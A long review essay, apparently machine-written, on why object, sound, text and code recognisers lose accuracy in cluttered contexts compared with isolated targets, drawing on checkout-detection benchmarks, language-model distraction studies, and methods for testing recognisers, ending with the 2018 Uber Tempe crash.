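However, pasting also creates new shortcuts. A cut-out has an abrupt edge and casts no shadow, so a network can learn to find products by their seams, which real checkout pictures don't have. The large gain from rendering fits this explanation. The rendering program, CycleGAN, learns to turn one kind of picture into another using two unmatched collections, and here it added shadows and more natural light. But it changes the whole picture, not just the edges, so the gain does not prove that seams were the problem. CycleGAN also needs real checkout pictures, although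 without labels, so the rendered set was not made from pictures of single products alone.

Varying how the objects blend into the background can also discourage this shortcut, because then no one type of edge marks an object. The RPC results suggest that variety matters more than quantity. Checkout accuracy was 55.26% with 100,000 training pictures, half pasted and half rendered, compared with 45.60% with 100,000 rendered pictures. Even 25,000 mixed pictures gave 49.68%. Doubling the mixed set to 200,000 added only 1.4 points.

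Pasting can help even when real scenes are plentiful. *Simple Copy-Paste is a Strong Data Augmentation Method for Instance Segmentation* (2020) reports significant improvements on COCO and LVIS, another collection of everyday scenes, with no extra computation during training. The training and test pictures in these collections are of the same kind, so the gains do not show that pasting prepares a network for unfamiliar kinds of scene. Pasting can also reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs, as it did when Xiao and colleagues trained a network on random backgrounds.

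### Better artificial scenes or real ones?

In *Data Priming Network for Automatic Check-Out*, Li, Du and colleagues (2019) began with rendered pictures alone, for which the original checkout accuracy on RPC was 45.60%. They raised it to 80.51%, mostly by choosing training pictures more carefully.

1. Their own version of the detector reached 60.98%, probably because they cut the products out more accurately.
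2. Leaving out unrealistic poses raised this to 70.80%. A bag of crisps is unlikely to stand on its edge, so the program compared the area of each view with the product's largest view and dropped any view below 45% of it.
3. Further training on real checkout pictures raised accuracy to 77.91%. These pictures had no labels, so the detector's own answers served as labels. A second part of the network estimated the total number of products, and the program kept a picture only if this estimate matched the number of confident detections. About 91% of the selected data was correct, compared with 65% when the program relied on the detector alone.
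4. Adding the pasted pictures gave the final 80.51%.

The real pictures in the third step came from the test set, so the result doesn't show how well the detector would handle a counter it had never seen. A shop could reasonably take the same step with unlabelled pictures from its own camera. Without the third step, training on both kinds of artificial picture gave 72.83%.

In *Automatic Check-Out via Prototype-based Classifier Learning from Single-Product Exemplars*, Chen, Wei and colleagues instead trained on the 6,000 validation scenes, including their labels and bounding boxes.

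| Detector | Scenes used in training | Checkout accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, without test pictures | 200,000 artificial | 72.83 |
| Li and colleagues, full method | 200,000 artificial and selected test pictures | 80.51 |
| Chen and colleagues, plain detector | 6,000 real | 82.87 |
| Chen and colleagues, full method | 6,000 real | 86.69 |
| Chen and colleagues, full method with a stronger detector | 6,000 real | 92.05 |

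Chen and colleagues report 86.69%, which is 6.18 points above the earlier method. Their plain detector accounts for 2.36 of those points, so more than a third of the improvement probably comes from the real scenes rather than the new design.

The plain detector trained on six thousand pictures, a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, and still listed everything correctly in most new pictures. This suggests that training on a sample of arrangements can be enough if the new arrangements come from the same source, whereas Volokitin and colleagues claimed that a network would need to train with every possible arrangement of flankers.

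Chen and colleagues' full method gives each product a prototype, which is the average of the network's responses to eight turntable photographs. A small network turns each prototype into the weights for one class, and the detector uses these weights to score every box it proposes. The average of all 200 prototypes serves as a background class, which helps reject boxes that contain only part of a product. Prototypes from turntable photographs worked slightly better (86.69%) than prototypes from products in the checkout pictures (85.65%). Using a single turntable photograph per product still gave 85.21%.

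These results suggest that isolated photographs contain enough information to name the products on a counter. They don't show that a detector could recognise a new product from such photographs alone, because the network had already seen all 200 products in real scenes. Shops need this ability when their stock changes, but Chen and colleagues leave it to future work.

The best evidence for training without labelled scenes is a score of 93.11% on RPC-Dataset's *RPC-Leaderboard*, whose stated rules allow training only on the single-product photographs. Teams submit their own results, so this figure is less certain than the others. A 2025 detector that also trained on the 6,000 real scenes reached 97.62%. Adding 46,000 artificial scenes, made by pasting pictures, to the training of a simpler version raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, so artificial scenes seem to add little once real ones are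 available.

Other work on shop cameras has moved closer to real conditions. *Training with Product Digital Twins for AutoRetail Checkout* (Yao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) generated pictures from 3D models of products, adjusting the viewpoint and light to resemble pictures of real customers at a checkout. Training on these gave more accurate counts than training on other artificial sets, and adding automatically labelled pictures of real checkouts improved the counts further. *Enhanced Self-Checkout System for Retail Based on Improved YOLOv10* (2024) avoids the gap by training and testing only on RPC's checkout scenes.

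Real pictures may also be easier to collect than Wei and colleagues assumed. The training set in *Bridging the Catalog-to-Real Gap* (2026) has 196,531 real photographs of 26,910 products, or about seven each. People drew boxes around products in some shelf pictures, but other photographs came from a phone app that labels them automatically by scanning the barcode at the same time.

### A model that can ignore the cover

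No training set can contain everything that might hide an object, so compositional networks are built so they can treat part of the picture as something other than the object. *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) replaces the last stage of a convolutional network with three components.

- Part detectors respond to local patterns, such as a wheel or a window.
- A spatial model for each class describes which parts to expect at each position. A class can have several such models for different viewpoints.
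- An occluder model describes the responses that other things tend to produce, whatever the class.

At every position, the network can explain what it finds either as the expected part of the object or as a cover. In a simplified form that leaves out how common covers are,

score of a class = product over all positions of the larger of P(response | class) and P(response | cover)

In this invented example, the picture has four positions and a bush hides the last quarter of a car. Under the occluder model, each response has a probability of 0.1.

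| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 (bush) | Score without occluder model | Score with occluder model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0512 |
| Bus | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0024 | 0.0024 |

Without the occluder model, the network classifies the car as a "bus" because the fourth position, which is covered by a bush, outweighs three clear views of the car. The occluder model raises the value for "car" at that position from 0.001 to 0.1, and "car" then wins by a factor of about 21. The network also learns which positions are covered, although its training labels identify only the object.

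The 2020 paper reports that an ordinary network still did not recognise partly hidden objects reliably after training on heavily hidden ones, and that the compositional network did better. A longer paper, also called *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), reports similar gains with three different base networks. The best results came from combining features that are hardly affected by whatever covers the object with a step that finds the cover and discards it. If this holds generally, the compositional design improves recognition of partly hidden objects in a way that additional training does not.

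It did not hold in Kassaw and colleagues' test with naturally hidden objects, where CompositionalNet came last. One possible reason is that the spatial model needs each part to be roughly in its expected position, and objects in video frames vary in position and size. Another is that the covering object may look like part of the target. The network can discard a bush in front of a car, but the wheel of a second car fits the spatial model for "car" quite well.

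### Separating objects before naming them

A system that has to name several objects must do more than divide a picture into object and cover. In 2017 Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton trained a capsule network, the type of network that produced uncrowding in Doerig and colleagues' experiments, to read pairs of overlapping handwritten digits. A stroke may belong to either digit, and the network assigns it mainly to the digit that agrees best with the other strokes. But the training pictures also contained overlapping digits, so success on similar pictures is weak evidence that the network can handle new kinds of arrangement. Doerig and colleagues provide better evidence, because they trained their networks on the vernier and the groups of shapes only in separate pictures.

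Slot attention, a method from 2020, separates objects by making "slots" compete for patches. Each slot is a list of numbers that should come to describe one object. A softmax, the same formula used in ordinary attention, divides a total weight of 1 for each patch among the slots. Each slot is then updated from the weighted average of all patches, and the process repeats several times.

The repetition matters when the object is small. Suppose a banana covers 6 of 196 patches and there are two slots, one for the banana and one for everything else. If each patch's score for its own slot is 3 points higher than for the other, each banana patch gives 95% of its weight to the banana slot, and each of the other 190 patches gives that slot 5%. Because the other patches are so numerous, the banana makes up only 39% of the slot's average. If further rounds increase the advantage to 6 points, its share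 rises to 93%.

The slots are not tied to particular classes, so the same network can in principle handle new combinations of objects. A user can also add slots for a scene with more objects than any training picture. The early demonstrations mostly used artificial scenes with simple shapes, where colour alone often shows which patches belong together. It is much harder to separate a patterned cushion from the patterned sofa it sits on.

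Current segmentation models learn from large numbers of outlines that people have drawn or checked. Many can outline whatever object lies at a given point in a picture without naming it. A classifier can then receive the object alone, which makes the task closer to recognizing it in isolation. This would have helped with the cat in Rosenfeld and colleagues' work, which was labeled correctly when they blackened the pixels around it.

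But removing the surroundings also removes useful evidence, as Xiao and colleagues' test with black backgrounds showed. The outline also has to be right. Li and colleagues could cut out products fairly easily because each one was alone on a turntable, but a dozen overlapping packets on a counter are much harder to separate without knowing what they look like.

### Sayre's paradox

Researchers met this difficulty in handwriting recognition. In a printed word, gaps separate the letters, so a program can split the word at the gaps and then identify each letter. Joined handwriting has no such gaps, so a program has to find where a letter starts and ends to recognise it, but has to recognise the letter to find where it starts and ends. Kenneth Sayre described this problem in 1973, and it is now called Sayre's paradox.

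A joint method avoids this problem by choosing the cuts and the letters together. It considers many possible cuts, names the pieces each would produce, and picks the combination that fits best. Suppose somebody writes "cloud" and the first strokes could be "d" or "cl". A program scores "d" at 0.6, "c" at 0.7 and "l" at 0.8, so "cl" gets 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If it cut the word first, it would choose "d" and read "doud". A joint method that also checks a list of words would choose "cloud", even though "cl" scored lower than "d".

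The program can compare the possible divisions without working through each one separately. If it first breaks the word into 12 small strokes, there are 2,048 ways to group neighbouring strokes into letters. But if no letter has more than four strokes, the remaining divisions use only 42 different groups. The program can score each group once, then work from left to right and keep the best reading up to each stroke.

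Modern detectors handle the paradox in a similar way. The detectors that Chen and colleagues used propose many overlapping boxes, score each one for every product and for background, and then discard the lower-scoring boxes that cover the same place. The detector can therefore try to name what is in both a poor box around half a packet and a better box before it discards the poor one. Li and colleagues also delay the decision until there is more evidence, by checking that two separate counts agree.

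Joint methods still need the right division to be among the candidates and to be scored correctly. Wei and colleagues found that their detector missed products, confused similar ones, reported products that weren't there and had trouble where products lay close together. A word list can correct "doud" to "cloud", but the other items on a shopping list are much less useful for correcting a mistake, because almost any combination of products is a possible purchase.

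### More data or a better design?

On RPC, changing the training pictures improved accuracy far more than changing the design. Accuracy rose from 0.01% with pictures of single products to 56.68% with artificial scenes, and a plain detector of a similar type reached 82.87% with real scenes. With the same real scenes, Chen and colleagues' new components added 3.82 points, and a stronger detector added another 5.36. Most of the other designs have not been compared so directly with better training data. Extra layers can replace the recurrent connections that once seemed necessary for recognizing hidden objects, and models that crop a picture themselves still have to find the right region.

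Models trained on billions of general web images have done well on both ObjectNet and fragmented outlines, without anyone having to collect an example of each new arrangement. But it is hard to know which arrangements were absent from the training images, so the models' success may reflect familiarity as much as an ability to handle new scenes.

Adding more data is not always the best way to improve recognition, however. *What Matters for Grocery Product Retrieval with Open Source Vision Language Models* (Maminta and Atienza, 2026) compared 190 models on matching grocery products. Training on filtered collections instead of raw web data improved accuracy by up to 16.6%, a larger gain than came from doubling the model's size. This agrees with the RPC finding that a varied set of 25,000 pictures beat a uniform set four times as large, although the study did not compare isolated products with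 crowded ones.

Broadly trained models also still miss some fine distinctions. In *PRISM* (2025), SigLIP had to match photographs from real stores to the right product, and many of the photographs had several items and cluttered backgrounds. Its first choice was right 38.58% of the time, and its top 35 choices included the right product 74.42% of the time. Without a score for the same products on plain backgrounds, we can't tell how much of the error comes from clutter and how much from similar packaging.

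The high scores on RPC have a similar limit. Its test pictures contain new combinations of products, but the white board, the overhead camera and the 200 products stay the same. A shop with a dark conveyor belt would also change the background, as the new camera sites did for Beery and colleagues' animal classifier, and the 97.62% score on the white board does not predict how well a detector would work there.

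## Does the same failure occur in sound, text and code?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from pictures, but some of the causes it points to have nothing to do with vision. One is training on examples that contain little besides a single target. If such causes matter, programs that recognise sounds, facts or programming errors should have a context gap too. As with pictures, demonstrating the gap requires a paired test, which studies of text often include but studies of sound and code rarely do.

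### Bird calls

Biologists leave microphones running in the wild and use programs to work out which birds were calling. These soundscape recordings pick up sound from every direction, including wind, insects and several birds at once. The programs learn mostly from focal recordings, in which someone pointed a directional microphone at one bird. Volunteers have uploaded hundreds of thousands of these to the website Xeno-Canto.

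In *BirdSet*, Rauch, Schwinger and colleagues (2024) trained networks on about 528,000 focal recordings of 9,734 species and tested them on soundscapes from seven collections. Most of the networks receive a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time along one axis and pitch along the other, so they can use the same designs as image classifiers. The table shows results for one of these, the convolutional network ConvNeXt, on five-second segments from five of the collections.

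| Collection | Species | Labelled calls per segment | Top answer correct (%) | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon basin | 132 | 1.0 | 36 | 0.72 |
| Hawaii | 25 | 1.6 | 44 | 0.79 |
| Sapsucker Woods, New York | 81 | 0.2 | 53 | 0.93 |
| Sierra Nevada | 56 | 0.8 | 65 | 0.83 |
| NIPS4BPlus, Europe | 51 | 9.8 | 64 | 0.92 |

The top answer is correct if the species with the highest score calls in the segment. The ranking score is the chance that a segment with a given species scores higher for that species than a segment without it, so guessing would give 0.5. Across all seven collections, ConvNeXt's ranking score averaged 0.85, but its top answer was correct only 51% of the time. The two measures can disagree because ranking compares different segments for one species, while the top answer depends on comparing different species within one segment. If a local insect raises one species'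 score in every segment, the ranking score for that species hardly changes, but the species may become the top answer in all of them.

These scores do not measure a context gap, because there are no matching scores for focal recordings. Rauch and colleagues consider focal recordings unsuitable for this kind of test because the labels usually name the species without marking when it calls. Some errors may occur because certain species are hard to tell apart even in a clean recording. Unfamiliar species are a less likely cause. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) recommends training each network only on the species in its test collection to rule this out. When Rauch and colleagues trained ConvNeXt this way, its top answer was right 52% of the time, almost the same as before.

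They attribute the low scores for the Amazon and Hawaii to overlapping calls and to local noise that is rare in focal recordings. The table gives little support for overlap as the cause, because NIPS4BPlus has six times as many calls per segment as Hawaii, yet ConvNeXt did much better on it. The number of calls is only a rough measure of overlap, since one bird may call repeatedly. Having more species in a segment also makes it easier for the top answer to match one of them, though this doesn't explain the high ranking score. Local noise may therefore matter more than overlap.

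Soundscapes also differ from focal recordings in distance and microphone. A distant call is fainter, has echoes and loses much of its high-pitched detail. These changes are more like shrinking and blurring a picture than adding clutter to it. Researchers could separate these effects by playing the same focal recording through a loudspeaker at several distances and recording it with both types of microphone.

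Overlap is easier to isolate in sound than in pictures. Sound waves add together, so mixing two recordings gives nearly what a microphone would have picked up if both birds had called at once, without the seams that pasted objects leave in a picture. Rauch and colleagues mixed recordings and added background noise during training, so the scores in the table come from networks that had already been trained on some clutter.

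### Irrelevant sentences in a solvable problem

Paired tests are easy to make in text because adding a sentence leaves the other words intact. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) started with 100 school arithmetic problems, each solvable by at least one of their prompting methods. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the task is to find Jessica's age, which is 24. The altered version adds that Claire's father was three times Jessica's age twenty years ago, which does not affect the answer.

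With one worked solution in the prompt, OpenAI's Codex solved 95% of the original problems. The researchers then made many versions of each problem by varying the topic, names and numbers in the added sentence. Of the problems the models had solved with basic prompts, they solved at most 18% in every version. This measure is strict, because a model that had a 95% chance of solving each of 40 versions, independently of the others, would get all 40 right only 13% of the time. The models were inconsistent, but a typical added sentence may have done far less harm than the 18% figure suggests.

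The added sentence did more harm when it shared more words with the problem, but the size of its numbers made no notable difference. In pictures, flankers that resemble the target also tend to do more harm, although the evidence was mixed. When a model attempted a problem 20 times, at least one attempt was right in 99.7% of cases, so the model could still solve nearly all the problems despite the added sentence. Telling it to ignore irrelevant information also helped.

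These models are now several generations old. In a more controlled test, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, found that irrelevant context still significantly affected both the choice of reasoning steps and the arithmetic. Training with strong distractors improved results even on problems unlike those in training. Training with flankers carried over less well in Volokitin and colleagues' networks.

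Related text can also help a model answer a question, as a familiar background helps with recognizing an object. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the unfinished sentence "In Argentina, people speak the language of". Its top continuations included "love" and "football", but they shifted to words such as "Spanish" when the prompt began with a sentence saying that Russian is the main language of Russia. Irrelevant sentences slightly lowered the score of the right answer in most of the models tested.

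An added sentence can change the answer to an arithmetic problem, whereas a mug beside a banana never changes what the banana is. If the text went on to correct Claire's age, Jessica's would change too. Shi and colleagues therefore had to check by hand that the sentences they added didn't change the answers. A model can't safely ignore a sentence until it has worked out what the sentence implies. Exam problems usually contain only relevant information, so a model can reasonably learn from them to try to use every sentence, much as it can reasonably learn from ordinary photographs to treat water as evidence for sea lions.

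### Finding a fact in a long document

In another common test, a model has to answer a question about one sentence hidden in a long document. If the question repeats words from the sentence, the model can find it by matching words. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NOLIMA*, removed this overlap by wording the question differently. For example, the document mentions that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is which character cannot eat brandade. The model has to know that brandade contains fish.

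GPT-4o, one of the best models in the test, was right 99.3% of the time in short texts but only 69.7% in texts of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Most of the other models lost more than half of their short-text score. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 30.6% at 4,000 tokens to 4.0% at 32,000. Adjusting how the model represents positions in the text to suit each question raised these scores to 38.0% and 8.3%.

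Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, ran a similar test on stronger models and much longer texts. They asked a direct and an indirect question about each hidden sentence. The direct question might be "Who cannot eat fish-based meals?" and the indirect one "Who cannot eat brandade?" The table shows how many of 16 answers were right in texts of 10,000 and 700,000 characters.

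| | Direct, short text | Direct, long text | Indirect, short text | Indirect, long text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 | 15 | 16 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 16 | 11 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 | 16 | 16 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 9 | 14 | 8 |
| o3-mini | 14 | 5 | 11 | 2 |

GPT-5, a model from 2025, showed almost no gap here, so the failure is not inevitable in language models. Sonnet 4.5 lost almost half of its correct answers, but the longer text was close to the maximum length it can accept. Sixteen answers is also a very small sample. Sonnet 4.5 got 6 indirect questions right at 500,000 characters and 11 at 600,000, a difference that probably means little. Banerjee and colleagues used two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but not in this comparison.

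### Failed search or failed recognition?

A wrong answer about a long document may mean that the model never found the relevant sentence, or that it found the sentence but failed to infer what it implied. Comparing direct and indirect questions helps separate these causes. Gemini 3 Flash missed about as many indirect questions in the short text as in the long one, so it had trouble with the inference, not the length. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered every indirect question in the short text and every direct question in the long one. It failed mainly on indirect questions in the long text, which required both finding the sentence and making the inference.

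Sayre's paradox about handwriting applies to long texts in a milder form. A sentence about being vegan has no obvious connection with brandade unless the model links brandade to fish, so the model has to recognise the sentence as relevant in order to find it. A person searching a 700,000-character book without an index would have the same problem. The loss in long texts is therefore more like a visual search for one letter among many than the crowding of a digit by its neighbours.

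Banerjee and colleagues made searching easier by hiding the two facts needed to answer each question among thousands of clearly unrelated facts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash were right at least 98% of the time, even with a million characters of text. Length alone therefore caused almost no loss in these two models, although one might expect some when attention is spread over many distractors. However, the task required little beyond finding the facts. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that accuracy falls with length even when a model retrieves the right information, which suggests that length can also impair how a model uses a fact after finding it.

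The content of the other text matters as well as its length. *UNREAL* (2026) tested this on Modarressi and colleagues' questions by always including the right passage and varying the others. Passages that a search program had picked as relevant to the question hurt performance more than the same number of random passages, and the difference grew with more passages.

Asking a model to cite the lines that support its answer sometimes improves the answer. In Banerjee and colleagues' long texts, this raised the accuracy of the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 points. It may help for the same reason that pointing at each object helps a vision-language model to count. But it made GPT-4o less accurate: at 200,000 characters, GPT-4o answered 14 of the 16 indirect questions correctly without citations and only 7 with them.

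Checking citations also exposes answers that are right for the wrong reason. When the text contained a second relevant sentence, the open model GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer 28% of the time, but gave both the right answer and the right supporting lines only 8% of the time. An image classifier is right by the same kind of luck when it still labels a photograph "snorkel" after someone has erased the snorkel.

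### Flaws in program code

Programmers divide code into functions, short blocks that each do one job. A language model may recognise a security flaw when given only the function that contains it, but miss the same flaw in a project with thousands of functions, which would be much like missing a banana on a crowded table.

However, a function on its own often lacks the information needed to judge it. A function that divides by a number without checking for zero is harmless if every part of the program that calls it checks the number first, and faulty if one part does not. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) explains that many real flaws depend on code outside the function. The surrounding code can therefore change the right answer, as context can in the arithmetic problems, and an isolated function is more like a partly hidden object than a whole one. According to the same paper, adding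 the surrounding code is not enough to solve the problem.

Choosing the additional code carefully works better. In *DREA* (2026), one language model proposes a possible flaw and directs a smaller one to fetch the code that would confirm or refute it. The paper attributes most of its improvement in detection to this targeted search. Here more context raised accuracy, the opposite of a context gap, because it supplied missing evidence.

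The number of flaws found can overstate what a model has recognised. For both DREA and a version that received only single functions, between 26% and 55% of the correct detections rested on incorrect reasoning. A model can also find every flaw by calling all code faulty. *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* (2025) therefore argues for pairing each faulty function with its repaired version and passing a model only if it can tell them apart. These pairs change the target within the same surroundings, whereas a paired test of recognition in context keeps the target and changes the surroundings.

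False alarms become a serious problem in whole projects because most of the code has no flaw. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) sorted 5,896 false alarms by cause. In 63.33%, the tool had misclassified the role of some point in the program. Another 14.60% arose because the tool had lost part of the context that connects one function to another, so at least these were caused by too little context rather than too much.

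*Antaeus* (2026) comes closest in design to a paired test. It gives the same model, Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4, either isolated functions or selected context from the whole project. It runs each test three times, records how often the model rediscovers each known flaw and averages the number of false alarms. This is a sound way to find out whether adding context is worthwhile. But isolating a function removes both the clutter and any evidence elsewhere in the project, so the difference between the two conditions combines any harm from the clutter with any benefit from the evidence. To measure the context gap itself, researchers would have to test the model on the function together with all the code needed to judge it, and then on the same code inside the full project.

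## How should a recogniser be tested for use in uncontrolled conditions?

A paired test measures how much accuracy a recogniser loses in the chosen scenes. Anyone planning to use it on a road or in a warehouse also needs to know how it will perform in scenes that nobody chose. No test can include them all, so what a good result means depends on how the tester picked the scenes.

### A paired test with 500 targets

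In this invented example, a tester shows a system 500 targets alone and then the same 500 in scenes.

| | Right in the scene | Wrong in the scene | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 380 | 95 | 475 |
| Wrong alone | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 385 | 115 | 500 |

The system's accuracy is 95% on targets shown alone and 77% on targets in scenes, a context gap of 18 points. A tester who had only the isolated score would expect 25 errors in 500 scenes and get 115. Studying the 25 isolated errors would help little, because they include only 20 of the targets missed in scenes, and the system recognised the other 95 correctly in isolation.

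McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, checks whether such a gap could be luck. It ignores the 400 targets with the same result both times. If scenes made no difference, each of the other 100 would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

(95 − 5)² / (95 + 5) = 81

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so luck is not a believable explanation for a value of 81. The size of the gap is less certain. With 500 targets, its 95% confidence interval is about 14 to 22 points.

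Both calculations treat every target as a separate piece of evidence. If the 500 targets were 25 mugs photographed 20 times each, the system might fail on all 20 pictures of one mug for the same reason, so the interval should be wider.

### More scenes than anyone can test

Suppose a tester lists ten factors that might matter, such as the target's size, the share of it that is hidden, the light and the number of objects nearby. With only four values for each factor, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At one picture every ten seconds, day and night, covering them all for a single target would take about four months, and adding an eleventh factor would increase that to sixteen months.

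Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, describe a graphics program that draws one object using 13 settings, including the camera's position, the lighting and the object's texture. With 1,000 values for each setting, the program could produce 10³⁹ different images. At 30 images per second, a person sees roughly a billion a year. Yuille and Liu argue from such numbers that finite test sets are misleading.

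1. The usual method of testing assumes that the training and test images are random samples from one source, and that both samples are large enough to represent it.
2. Every additional object or factor multiplies the number of possible images, so even a huge collection contains a tiny fraction of them.
3. Situations that are rare in the collection hardly affect the average score, even if an error there would be disastrous. One of their examples is a baby sitting in the road.
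4. A program can therefore combine a high average score with terrible failures. Testers should look for the worst cases, as engineers do when they test aeroplanes.

An average score can hide a detector's failures from particular viewpoints. In one test, a detector looked for a sofa in computer-generated pictures from 14 viewpoints. Its average precision was 1.0 from two viewpoints and 0.1 from the worst. The mean over all 14 was about 0.6, even though the detector nearly always failed from some positions high above the sofa.

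The number of possible images is less of an obstacle than Yuille and Liu suggest. A poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one. Similarly, 1,000 images drawn at random from 10³⁹ would estimate average accuracy to within about three percentage points. The difficulty is that nobody can draw a random sample of all the scenes a car will meet. Their argument is stronger for rare situations, which a random sample mostly misses however well it estimates the average.

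They also thought the networks of the time were highly unlikely to cope with so many combinations, because the training sets would have to be impossibly large. Later evidence weakens this part of the argument. Madan (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, reports that networks did substantially better on new combinations of object and viewpoint when the same number of training pictures covered more combinations. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, likewise found that the variety of the training data mattered, and that quantity alone did not enable networks to handle new combinations.

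According to Uselis and colleagues, varied training pushes a model towards representing an image as a sum of separate parts, one for each property. They prove that a model with this structure can handle every combination of properties after seeing only a few. For ten properties with four values each, 40 such parts would replace about a million separate patterns. When they tested the pretrained models CLIP and DINO, the results were better than chance but still imperfect.

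Testers can't assume that a system that copes with each difficulty separately will cope with them together. In Fatima and colleagues' experiment, for example, small size and a foreign background compounded each other.

Restricting where the system operates also reduces the number of combinations. Yuille and Liu expect networks to do very well on medical images because the surroundings vary little. The pancreas, for example, is always close to the duodenum. A camera fixed above one checkout counter has a similar advantage.

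### Random scenes, covered pairs and worst cases

Testing a recogniser on a random sample of scenes from the place where it will be used gives an estimate of its failure rate there. A recogniser that passes every test may still fail in other scenes. If it failed in 1% of scenes, it would have a 4.9% chance of passing 300 in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). After 300 passes and no failures, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

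In general, the limit after n trials without a failure is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The rule works because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is close to e⁻³, or 5%. One failure in 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million scenes would take about three million scenes without a failure.

The rule requires independent trials and covers only the conditions sampled. Three hundred consecutive frames of a video show nearly the same scene, so they may provide little more evidence than one trial. A sample can also miss rare hazards. A hazard present in one scene in 1,000 has only a 26% chance of appearing in a random sample of 300 scenes.

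Testers can choose scenes deliberately to make sure that unusual conditions appear. One method, which software engineers use to test combinations of settings, is to choose scenes so that every pair of values from any two factors appears together at least once. For the ten factors above, 28 scenes are enough.

1. Split the factors into two groups of five, and number the four values of each factor from 1 to 4. A standard plan of 16 scenes covers every pair of values among five such factors.
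2. Apply this plan to both groups at once, so that the sixth factor always has the same value number as the first, the seventh the same as the second, and so on. These 16 scenes cover all the pairs except those in which two matched factors have different value numbers.
3. Add 12 scenes in which all the factors in one group have one value number and all those in the other group have a different one. There are 4 × 3 = 12 ways to do this, and they cover the missing pairs.

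If two particular values always cause a failure when they occur together, at least one of the 28 scenes will reveal it. The scenes may miss a failure that requires three values, because they can include at most 3,360 of the 7,680 possible triples. The method also does not test for factors that nobody put on the list. Because the scenes do not occur in the same proportions as in use, the share of failures among them is not an estimate of the failure rate in use.

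The remaining option is to search for failures. A simple search starts with a scene that the system gets right and tries all 30 ways of changing one factor. It keeps the change that most lowers the system's score for the target, then repeats from there. Four rounds take 120 tests. This can find combinations of four or more values that the 28 scenes miss, but it can stall when two changes lower the score only if made together.

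A failure found in this way shows that the system can fail, but not how often it will. For instance, the backgrounds that Xiao and colleagues chose to mislead a network caused far more errors than random ones did. A search that finds no failures proves even less, because a better search might have found some.

Yuille and Liu point out that a systematic search works best when researchers know the few factors that cause trouble. Programs that judge depth from two cameras, for example, have difficulty with surfaces that are shiny or lack texture, and computer graphics can vary both properties. For most visual tasks, there is no such short list of factors. Yuille and Liu suggest searching over larger changes, such as covering part of an object, but keeping only those that have little effect on human perception. Without that restriction, the search will soon produce pictures that nobody could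 recognise.

A search or a set of covered pairs can show which conditions are dangerous, and a random sample within each of those conditions can then measure how often the system fails. If a set of 1,200 scenes uses the four values of every factor equally often, each value appears 300 times. If the scenes are otherwise random and the system never fails, the 1% limit applies to each value separately, so the limit for night scenes does not depend on results in daylight.

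### A woman with a bicycle in Tempe

A recogniser in a car is one part of a larger system, and an accident investigation can show the consequences of the recogniser's errors. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car belonging to Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the NTSB, the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs how the system classified her.

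| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or not moving |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
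| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

In the 2018 crash of an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, the automated driving system detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road early and tracked her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not consider people crossing away from a crosswalk. The bicycle may also have contributed. Testers could have separated these explanations with four staged crossings, using a dummy with and without a bicycle, at a crosswalk and away from one.

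The wrong labels did so much harm because each time the label changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore kept losing the evidence that the woman was moving across the road. A system that had kept those positions could have predicted the danger without classifying her correctly.

The system limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, a car travelling at 45 miles per hour needs roughly 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in about 2.1 seconds at that speed. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would therefore have left just enough time to stop, even with the label "bicycle".

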